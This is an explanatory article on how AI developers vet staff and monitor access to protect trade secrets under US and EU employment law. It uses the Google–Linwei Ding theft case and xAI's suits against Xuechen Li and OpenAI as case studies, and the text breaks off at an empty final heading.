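# Personnel vetting and access monitoring at AI developers: protecting trade secrets within employment law

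## What AI developers protect, and from which insiders

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold information that rivals and foreign governments would pay a great deal for, and their staff must work with it every day. Personnel vetting, access control and access monitoring are ways to keep that information from leaving with an employee. Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties before granting access. Access control means setting technical and physical rules for who can reach what. Access monitoring means recording who reached which files, systems and rooms, and reviewing the records for signs of misuse. Employment, privacy and discrimination law limits how an employer may use all three.

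Much of this is new to the industry. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) was published the same month US prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI secrets. By then, Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years, but some smaller companies "just haven't thought about it at all", according to John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who had advised them.

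### What there is to steal

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, identified weights as the first asset to guard because everything expensive about a model goes into producing them: the computing power, the data and the developer's unpublished methods. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (its structure, which is set before training) and the computing power to run it, which is cheap by comparison.

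The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes it easier to notice and stop someone taking a copy out of the building or sending it across a network. Most people who use the weights at work also don't need to read the whole file, so a company can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that let a developer train better models, are much harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's sequel to its work on weights, describes secrets ranging from a complete training system of tens of thousands of lines of code to a tuning trick that a researcher can explain in a few sentences. The same method often exists in several places at once, such as code on a laptop, a design document, a chat thread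 and its inventors' memories. Valuable secrets also tend not to be bulky. Attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, is a compact idea, and experts at RAND's workshop thought that a similar insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A stolen method is in some respects worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it to improve every model they train afterwards instead of getting just one that works today. By the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But the thief needs the chips, data and engineers to use the method, or a buyer who has them.

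Stolen designs for chips and data centres are harder to put to use than stolen AI code. Someone who steals from a chip manufacturer still needs the resources to build the hardware, whereas AI code "can be repurposed pretty rapidly", Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios. Developers also protect their plans for what to research next, what to release and when. These plans are short enough to say aloud in meetings, where a hidden microphone can record them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

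### Who might take it

An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether employee, contractor or executive, who could misuse it by choice, under pressure or through carelessness. This includes nearly everyone on the payroll. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which draws on decades of government and corporate practice in personnel security, Martin and Mercer (2025) use the word only for the few who betray trust. They also note that the British government's authority on the subject switched from a narrow definition to a wide one in 2023, and now calls the dangerous minority "insider threats". The wide definition is more useful here because measures aimed at insiders usually affect the whole staff.

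In the familiar spy case, an insider sells secrets for money, but outsiders can also recruit people who have a grievance or a cause. Engineers who take secrets to a new job are far more common. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes several recent lawsuits between AI companies in which the employer alleges that an employee took model-related secrets in the last days of employment, hid the copying and went straight to a competitor. Some departing employees copy nothing, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former staff may not realise that something they know belongs to their old employer.

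A coerced insider may have been honest when hired. An extortionist can create leverage, for instance by asking for a small favour and later revealing that it was a crime. Others threaten relatives, and some governments pressure their own citizens who work abroad. A careless insider has no bad intent either. AI researchers come from a culture of open discussion, and a skilled questioner at a conference dinner can draw out a method from someone who thinks the conversation is about science. An impostor gets hired under a false name, or under their real name while working for someone else. A capable intelligence service can train its own people for years until they are strong candidates for sensitive posts.

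Nobody has good numbers on how common each kind of insider is. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is rarer. If so, pre-hire checks will miss most insiders because they have not yet turned. But Martin and Mercer also warn that the best insiders may never be caught, and a trained infiltrator seems more likely than a disgruntled engineer to escape detection. RAND's view that human approaches are the most worrying threat is a judgement based on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 specialists, not a count of incidents.

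### What the law calls a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The US version is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its chapter on trade secrets, which Congress amended in 2016 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, written down or not, on two conditions:

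- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

The statute names designs, methods, codes and plans but not weights, though its opening words, "all forms and types" of technical information, seem broad enough to cover them. It treats theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy as improper means of acquiring a secret. An employee who learned a secret properly still commits misappropriation by using or disclosing it without consent, if the employee knows of a duty to keep it secret. A rival may lawfully work out the same method independently or by taking apart a product.

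European Union law defines a trade secret in nearly the same way. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three requirements. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information; it must have commercial value because it is secret; and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. This was the EU's first common definition of a trade secret (Dubey, 2026, *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*).

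The directive is more explicit than the US definition about what employees may keep. Its preamble excludes from the definition the experience and skills that people gain in the normal course of a job. The passage just before the definition, which EU Monitor reproduces, adds that the directive gives no ground for limiting the use of skills honestly acquired, or for adding restrictions to employment contracts beyond those that EU or national law allows. Neither definition settles where general skill ends and a trade secret begins, and the line is hard to draw in AI research. An engineer who has overseen a hundred training runs leaves with a feel for what works, which is partly general competence and partly knowledge of the employer's training recipe.

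### Why "reasonable measures" matter

A company that does not take reasonable measures to guard its information can lose legal protection for it. Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, a law firm's briefing, warns that information may no longer count as a trade secret if the company cannot show that it took protective steps, and adds that the directive does not list those steps. In US criminal cases, the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, requires prosecutors to prove that the owner took reasonable measures to guard the secret, but not that it never got out.

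If a developer lets every employee open its best training recipe and keeps no record of who did, an engineer who takes the recipe to a competitor can argue in court that the company never treated it as a secret. Access lists and logs make theft harder and serve as evidence if it happens. The preamble to the European Union directive assumes that legitimate holders will protect their secrets and monitor their use.

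Trade secret law requires companies to take reasonable security measures, not perfect ones. Employment, privacy and discrimination law still limit which measures they can use.

### Vetting, access control, monitoring

Vetting is the earliest safeguard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security, each designed to withstand a stronger adversary than the last. They propose background screening of new hires from the third level, which is meant to stop insiders and organised criminals, but only for relevant roles, such as security work and research that involves many secrets. Screening is best suited to catching impostors. For employees who become a threat after they are hired, some employers use continuous vetting, repeating the checks or keeping them up to date while the person has access. How well vetting works is less certain than its long use suggests. Martin and Mercer,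 who are sympathetic to the field, concede that many of its established practices have only limited evidence behind them.

Access control rests on the rule of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their current job needs. Adherence tends to slip because people keep their old permissions when they change teams, a problem security staff call privilege creep. After a few years, an engineer can have access to far more than the job requires. Compartmentalisation applies the same rule to whole projects, so that staff on one cannot see the others.

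An example in RAND's report shows both. At an imaginary company, one team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen works on another team, which chooses training data, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. Under a need-to-know rule, she asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which is enough for her to do her job. If she later decides to steal the recipe, or if someone breaks into her account, only the summary can be taken. At the next level up, each project has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and the summary travels through a logged channel that raises an alert because nobody has sent anything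 between those two projects before.

Dr. Chen does nothing wrong in this story, but her work gets slower with each step up in strictness. At the strictest level, she does not know who is on the other team.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the first two tools miss. Martin and Mercer write that access control systems are "never watertight", and some people must have full access for work to get done. Software can model each account's normal activity and flag departures from it, such as a sudden rise in downloads or a first visit to an unfamiliar project. Other tools detect protected files leaving the company's systems. Neither kind of tool can record what a researcher remembers. Counihan and colleagues advise closer monitoring of valuable employees who are selling equity, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign. This is sensible if theft clusters around departures, but it singles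 out people for lawful behavior, and most of them will leave with only their experience.

This last gap pushes companies that fear losing methods towards controls on people's lives as well as their files. The fourth level in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scheme, meant to withstand the ordinary operations of leading state intelligence services, includes approval for foreign travel, reports on personal relationships that could expose someone to pressure, and searches when people leave secure rooms. The fifth adds a ban on remote work with the secrets and possibly living quarters on site. The specialists whom RAND consulted disagreed mainly about whether measures like these were worth the cost. Most of those who wanted strong security accepted that it was costly, and most of those who stressed the cost accepted that the security was needed.

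Nearly all of that burden falls on people who will never steal anything. Companies check every applicant to catch the rare impostor, and log everyone's activity throughout the working day. A company could reduce the burden by checking and monitoring fewer people, but it would then have to select them by some criterion, such as the files they can open, their plans to resign or their nationality. Some of these criteria are lawful and others are not, and the law differs between California, Washington and Strasbourg. Companies, courts and governments have had to work out whom an employer may burden to protect a secret, by what means, and on what grounds.

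## Google and Linwei Ding: how file access is monitored

Google had logs, alerts, travel rules and a team of analysts when Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The company did not discover the uploads until the end of December 2023, three days after Ding resigned. Federal authorities arrested him in March 2024. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, and in August the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions. The case gives an unusually detailed public view of how an AI developer monitors access to its files, because prosecutors had to describe Google's security measures to prove that its documents were trade secrets.

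### A second career

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. He worked on the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for training. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that coordinates thousands of them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading such documents on 21 May 2022. Less than a month later, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, emailed him about a post as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock.

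Ding spent five months in China, from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded and was running his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI data centres. This was close to his work at Google. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he sent Zhisuan colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

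Counts of what Ding took vary. The Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages containing Google's AI trade secrets. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that prosecutors also gave a total of 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The smaller page count probably leaves out confidential material that prosecutors did not try to prove was a trade secret. The charges rested on 105 documents in seven categories, which covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that ties them together.

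### From the log to the locked laptop

Access monitoring starts with logging the account, time, device and place whenever someone signs in, opens a file, moves data or passes through a door. Google logged its employees' network activity, including transfers to cloud storage services, and required every device to identify itself before connecting. It kept badge times, login addresses and authentication records in one database. Investigators can use such logs to reconstruct what happened, but logging does not stop anyone from taking a file.

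The employer then needs a baseline of normal use to compare the log with. One engineer's baseline might be 30 documents a week, nearly all about GPU software, opened from California on weekdays. Google's automated tools and human analysts regularly assessed its database for signs of malicious activity, but the only test the Department of Justice described in detail was a simpler consistency check. If an account connected from an internet address in one place while its owner's badge opened a door in another, the security team received an "Impossible Location Signal".

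Another set of rules covers data leaving the network. Data loss prevention software checks whether an outgoing file is labelled confidential, matches a known sensitive document, is going to a personal account or is unusually large. Depending on the rule, the software blocks the transfer, records it or raises an alert. Google's system monitored and logged "certain data transfers", so it did not cover every transfer.

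Lowering the alert threshold makes it easier to catch someone who steals files slowly, but it also gives reviewers too many innocent people to check. Google detected an upload by Ding on 2 December 2023, a year and a half after he began uploading files, when he sent more to a second personal account while in China.

An alert shows that a transfer took place but not why, so a person has to review it. A Google investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He then signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public Google information. He did not mention his two companies or the more than 1,000 files stored in his first account. He kept his network access afterwards.

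Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned by email on 26 December and gave 5 January as his last day. Evidence at trial showed that he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, after he had signed the statement. Google's monitoring could hardly have caught the download, since the files went from his private account to his private machine.

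The final step is to suspend access, which Google did on about 29 December, after learning that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. The company cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from the previous year. Investigators also checked camera footage from the entrance to his building, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The employee was a former intern of Ding's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Security staff collected the laptop from Ding's home on 4 January, three days before his flight.

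Ding was exposed when Google learned of a talk he had given 35 days earlier. Google suspended him over a company he had not disclosed, and only then discovered the extent of the theft.

### Why a year of uploads went unnoticed

Google's logs had recorded Ding's uploads, and investigators found the records once they searched. The failure was in the rules and comparisons that should have distinguished those records from other employees'.

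Ding uploaded copies in a different form instead of the original files, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* pointed out that the data loss prevention system missed this intermediate step. A rule that recognises a document by its label or exact contents can easily miss a copy that has lost the label and changed format.

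Ding's copying probably went unnoticed for other reasons too. He had permission to read these documents for his job, so opening them looked like work. He also copied them slowly, at about 25 a week (1,255 over 49 weeks), and software that based its picture of his normal activity on those months would have classified the copying as routine. He used a personal account on Google's own cloud service, which may have looked less suspicious than an unfamiliar site.

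The alert in December is harder to excuse. Google had confirmed that an employee had transferred company files to a personal account, and a search of his records would have shown whether it was the first time. When Google ran that search three weeks later, it found the earlier transfers. Searching one person's records for a specific reason is much less intrusive than monitoring all staff more closely, which privacy law restricts, especially in Europe. In December, though, Google accepted a signed statement from Ding instead. That may be a reasonable way to treat most employees who send themselves a few files, since many of them will be telling the truth about why. But the statement contained only what Ding chose to disclose, while the logs recorded his transfers whether or not he was honest.

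Ding resigned on 26 December, 18 days after the interview in which he had promised he was not leaving, which gave Google another reason to look at him again. A rule that reopens any recent alert about an employee who resigns would have led Google back to him that day. It would also affect fewer people than monitoring likely leavers, as Counihan and colleagues advise.

The location check might also have helped. If Ding connected from a Chinese internet address on a day when the former intern scanned Ding's badge in California, the two records should have conflicted. Prosecutors have not said whether the check raised an alert. Badge records are weak evidence of where a person is because they show only where the badge is. Camera footage showed who was holding it, but Google reviewed the footage only after it suspected Ding.

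### What vetting could have found

Even a thorough background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Rongshu emailed him three years later, and he founded Zhisuan a year after that. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused him of lying about his professional credentials to Chinese investors, not to Google. The only fact known in 2019 with any apparent connection to what followed was his Chinese nationality, which he shared with many engineers who never stole anything.

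Only checks repeated during Ding's employment could have caught his outside roles, and Google relied mainly on employees to disclose them. Its employment agreement barred staff from other work that directly related to Google's business or conflicted with its interests. The company told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for those travelling to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran. The reporting rules depend on honesty, and someone who is stealing files has a strong reason to break them. Ding did not tell Google about either company, and he had someone else scan his badge.

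Disclosure rules are still worth having. Some employees don't realise that advising a friend's start-up is a conflict of interest, and being asked makes them think about it. The rules also let a company act on an undisclosed role before it can prove a theft. Ding's undisclosed role led Google to suspend him.

Ding's outside roles were not well hidden. Rongshu's chief executive introduced him to potential investors as its chief technology officer in April 2023, and Zhisuan joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, before he pitched it on stage in Beijing. An employer could ask everyone with access to its most valuable documents to declare their outside roles each year, then check a sample of the declarations against company registers and conference programmes. Such a check covers public professional activity, so it intrudes less than reading employees' messages. It would have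 to apply to everyone with that access, because searching only Chinese sources, and only for Chinese employees, would in effect select people by nationality.

Ding spent five months in China during the period when he was uploading files. The indictment does not make clear whether Google knew about or approved the trip, but a stay that long is a natural time to review which files an employee still needs, wherever the employee comes from.

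### Google's protective measures on trial

Ding's main defence was that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep its information secret. His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice, while a cartoon had been marked "Confidential". "No one seemed to know what the system was," said his attorney Grant Fondo, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

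The defence also argued that Google had already published some of the technology in patents, and that Ding's notes were like one piece of a large puzzle, of little value without the data centres on which Google had spent billions of dollars. Another of his lawyers, Lora Krsulich, told jurors, "You can be a bad employee. That is not a crime," and said prosecutors were turning a company's rules for its staff into criminal law.

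Prosecutors countered that, besides the logs and alerts, Google had guards, cameras, badge-only floors, two-factor authentication, confidentiality agreements and regular training. They also maintained that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose jobs related to them, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 160,000 people. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, work that had taken Google more than ten years.

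The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted Ding on all seven theft counts, one for each category of documents. It had to mark which documents it considered trade secrets, so it must have found that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect at least some documents in every category. On 29 June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or give him a new trial. He referred to "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

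Google kept its legal protection despite wide internal access and poor labelling. Both gave the defence its strongest arguments, however, and another company with messy permissions and fewer safeguards might lose that protection. Poor labelling also weakens security where data loss prevention rules depend on labels, because the software cannot block a confidential file that nobody has marked.

### Why theft was not espionage

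The same act can be theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, depending on who the thief means to benefit. For theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, which includes the defendant's own start-up, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, which the statute calls an instrumentality. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years for each count, compared with 10 for theft, and a maximum fine of $5 million, compared with $250,000.

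The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025, prosecutors increased these to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the new charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused because the law does not require this, Courthouse News reported. He also said at an April 2025 hearing that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country were involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

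There was evidence linking Ding to the Chinese government, but it dated from after his uploads ended in April 2023. That autumn, his presentations to investors cited Chinese state policy on AI. He applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" that matched international levels. An internal memo from December 2023 showed that Zhisuan planned to market itself to government agencies and universities.

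Prosecutors first tried to close this gap by asking the court to infer, from Ding's courting of state bodies in November, that he had already been planning to do so in the spring. Chhabria called that "too great a leap" at a hearing in May 2026. Prosecutors also relied on the download of December 2023, by which time Ding was clearly interested in government customers. Chhabria doubted that moving already stolen files to another device was a new theft. At the next hearing, covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, he added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial.

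Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026 and upheld the seven theft convictions. In a passage of the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. Even the evidence from late 2023 "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want to make money off the Chinese government. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

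The dates fit a simpler explanation better than the prosecutors' inference: Ding stole the files to get ahead in business, and began looking for government money once he had a company to fund. Twelve jurors accepted the prosecutors' inference, and a founder may well have state customers in mind before he writes to them, but that possibility is not proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the simpler explanation is right, Ding was more like an engineer who takes secrets to a new job than a spy, and controls designed to spot contact with foreign officials would have found little while he was copying the files.

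### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing his conviction.

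On 19 October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to the case: Zhisuan, the investment company behind MiraclePlus, two of that company's funds and a firm that one of the funds owns (VOA, 2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, but the sanctions do not freeze their assets. The State Department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it first used in February, against a Russian businessman and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It does not require proof of espionage, so the acquittal in August did not prevent the sanctions. The criminal case had only one defendant, and no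 jury has considered what MiraclePlus knew when an affiliate agreed to take seven per cent of Zhisuan.

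## xAI and Xuechen Li: engineers who leave for a competitor

In July 2025 Xuechen Li resigned from xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok chatbot, to take a job at OpenAI. California law protects that kind of move. xAI sued Li, alleging that he also took its files. A month later it sued OpenAI too, and it lost that case.

### What xAI says Li took

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) calls his access "restricted and controlled" but also says he was responsible for components across the company's entire technology stack. Such broad roles are common in small start-ups, but they leave little room for least privilege, the practice of giving employees only the access their work requires.

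In June and July 2025 xAI arranged for Li to sell about $7 million of his shares. He received the last of the cash on Friday 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage and tried to conceal the copying. He resigned the following Monday. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything. He was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

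The complaint describes the files only in general terms, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. xAI noticed the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent data theft. This was 17 days after the copying and ten days after Li had left.

xAI wrote to Li that day, and he hired a criminal defence lawyer. By xAI's account, he admitted at two meetings and in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files and covered his tracks. He then agreed to let investigators search his devices and accounts, but did not give them the password to the most important account, which he had changed after receiving the letter. His lawyer said Li did not remember it. This is one side's version, and Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

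### What the court ordered

Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer accepted at a hearing on 2 September 2025 that Judge Rita Lin would issue a temporary restraining order. Such an order keeps the situation unchanged until a court can hear the full arguments, and accepting one is not an admission of theft.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to return xAI's papers and list every place where he had kept its information within three business days. He also had to hand over his devices, accounts and passwords for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. xAI had asked for somewhat more, but Judge Lin limited the search to devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining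 the company, and let him buy new ones.

The order also barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with a competitor's staff or customers, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, courts cannot stop someone from taking a job. They can place conditions on the job if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, but not merely because of what the person knows. Li's restriction depended on particular files and would end when they were deleted, which brings it closer to a condition than a ban, although xAI would decide when that had happened.

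Li also could not easily comply, because the FBI had his phones and computers. Agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on both suits by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Li argued that listing where he had stored files would make him a witness against himself in a criminal case. Lin ordered him to sit for questioning but let him invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question.

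OpenAI withdrew its job offer. xAI's suit against Li was still pending in June 2026, the latest point at which its status was reported.

### The suit against OpenAI

In its second suit, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's source code and data centre plans. It alleged that Li and another engineer had copied code, but its complaint about a senior finance executive was mainly that he knew a lot. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that "mere access is not misuse" and that xAI never alleged that anyone had transferred source code to OpenAI.

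xAI relied heavily on timing. A recruiter had sent Li a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage site the day before the alleged copying, and OpenAI made its offer only afterwards. OpenAI replied that the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder to which Li could not upload anything. The sequence of events fits a plan to buy secrets, but it fits ordinary recruitment equally well.

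Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)*, 2026). An employee can be liable just for copying files improperly. To hold the new employer liable, xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets, had induced the theft, or was responsible for what its employees did with them at work. Li never started at OpenAI, so he could not have used anything there. Beck Reed Riden points out that the order keeping him out of the job weakened xAI's second case.

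The other engineer started work, but xAI itself alleged he had deleted the code beforehand. Before the February ruling, Lin had warned that one of xAI's arguments about a hired worker came within "a hair's breadth" of basing liability on "mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

xAI then asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, because it should have investigated before suing, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. A new version of the complaint focused on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed that too, this time without leave to amend. Treating such questions as inducement, she wrote, could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", as quoted in Bloomberg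 Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

A company can sometimes prove from the outside that a rival used its trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden cites *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), in which a self-driving car company won an injunction against a rival linked to its former chief executive. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. Similar evidence would be harder to find against a leading AI lab, because these labs release new capabilities so often that another would hardly stand out.

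### Why an employer cannot forbid the move

In many US states, xAI could have asked Li to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some period after leaving. But Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions chiefly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow or reasonable restraints on employees.

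Two additions to California's non-compete ban took effect in 2024. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful even to include a non-compete clause in an employment contract, and required employers to tell affected staff that their existing clauses were void. Section 16600.5 applies the ban wherever and whenever the employee signed, and lets employees sue for damages and legal fees. An AI company therefore can't avoid the ban by having a new hire sign in Texas, at least if the dispute reaches a California court.

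Employers elsewhere can also argue inevitable disclosure, the theory that a person whose new job closely resembles the old one will unavoidably use the old employer's secrets. Under this theory, a court may keep the person out of the new job even if they signed no non-compete and took nothing. A federal appeals court in Chicago accepted the theory in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), upholding an order that kept a manager out of his new job at a rival drinks company for several months.

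California's courts reject the theory. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete after the fact, imposing a restriction the employee never agreed to or had a chance to bargain over. Federal judges in California have taken the same view in cases under the federal act.

An employer can't get the same result with a broad confidentiality clause either. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court struck down confidentiality terms that in effect barred a former employee from working in the securities industry. The agreement xAI had Li sign covers "know-how" and any non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage. If xAI tried to enforce that wording to stop an engineer from using what they remember, the engineer could raise the same objection.

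### What an employer can still do

Section 16600 does not stop an employer from protecting its own systems and property. When an engineer gives notice, the company can limit their access to what they need to hand over their work. It can also pay them to stay at home through the notice period, as xAI did with the second engineer. But these measures only limit losses after notice, and Li gave notice three days after the alleged copying. Ding also made his last known download before resigning.

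Companies can find those earlier losses by reviewing recent downloads, and Counihan and colleagues recommend checking logs whenever an employee leaves. If xAI had checked Li's records when he resigned on 28 July, it might have found the transfer while he was still on the payroll. A company could check the last 60 or 90 days for everyone who leaves, whatever their nationality or destination, mostly using records it already keeps.

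An exit interview is useful even when nobody has stolen anything. In its answer to the second suit, OpenAI (2025) alleged that xAI had staff use personal messaging apps for work and kept sending company information to some employees' phones after they left. If so, an honest engineer could leave with xAI's secrets in a chat history. The interviewer can ask about such messages and arrange to have them deleted. The company should also collect its laptops and preserve them and the logs, without wiping anything, until it has finished its checks.

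Employers usually ask leavers to sign a certificate reminding them of their duties, and Counihan and colleagues advise making it a sworn one. According to xAI, the company relied on Li's certificate and didn't investigate further. Google made much the same mistake with Ding's signed statement. The certificate was more useful afterwards, since two of xAI's five claims against Li rest on it. An employer can't withhold earned wages to get a signature, and a refusal to sign proves little. The finance executive declined to sign, and xAI still had no evidence that he had taken anything. The reminder should be limited to secrets and property, because exit terms that forbid criticism of the company raise separate legal problems.

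If the checks show that files are missing, the employer can sue over them. xAI obtained its order against Li five days after filing suit. Such orders may now need to cover software as well as documents. In a California case described in Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a judge found that a former employee and his new company had violated a restraining order by continuing to run AI agents that they had built with the old employer's information or that still had access to it.

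The new employer can reduce the risk too. OpenAI says it requires all new hires to agree not to bring in or use confidential information from earlier jobs. The agreement protects the company in court and gives the engineer a reason to refuse if a new colleague asks for that information.

### Remembering what failed

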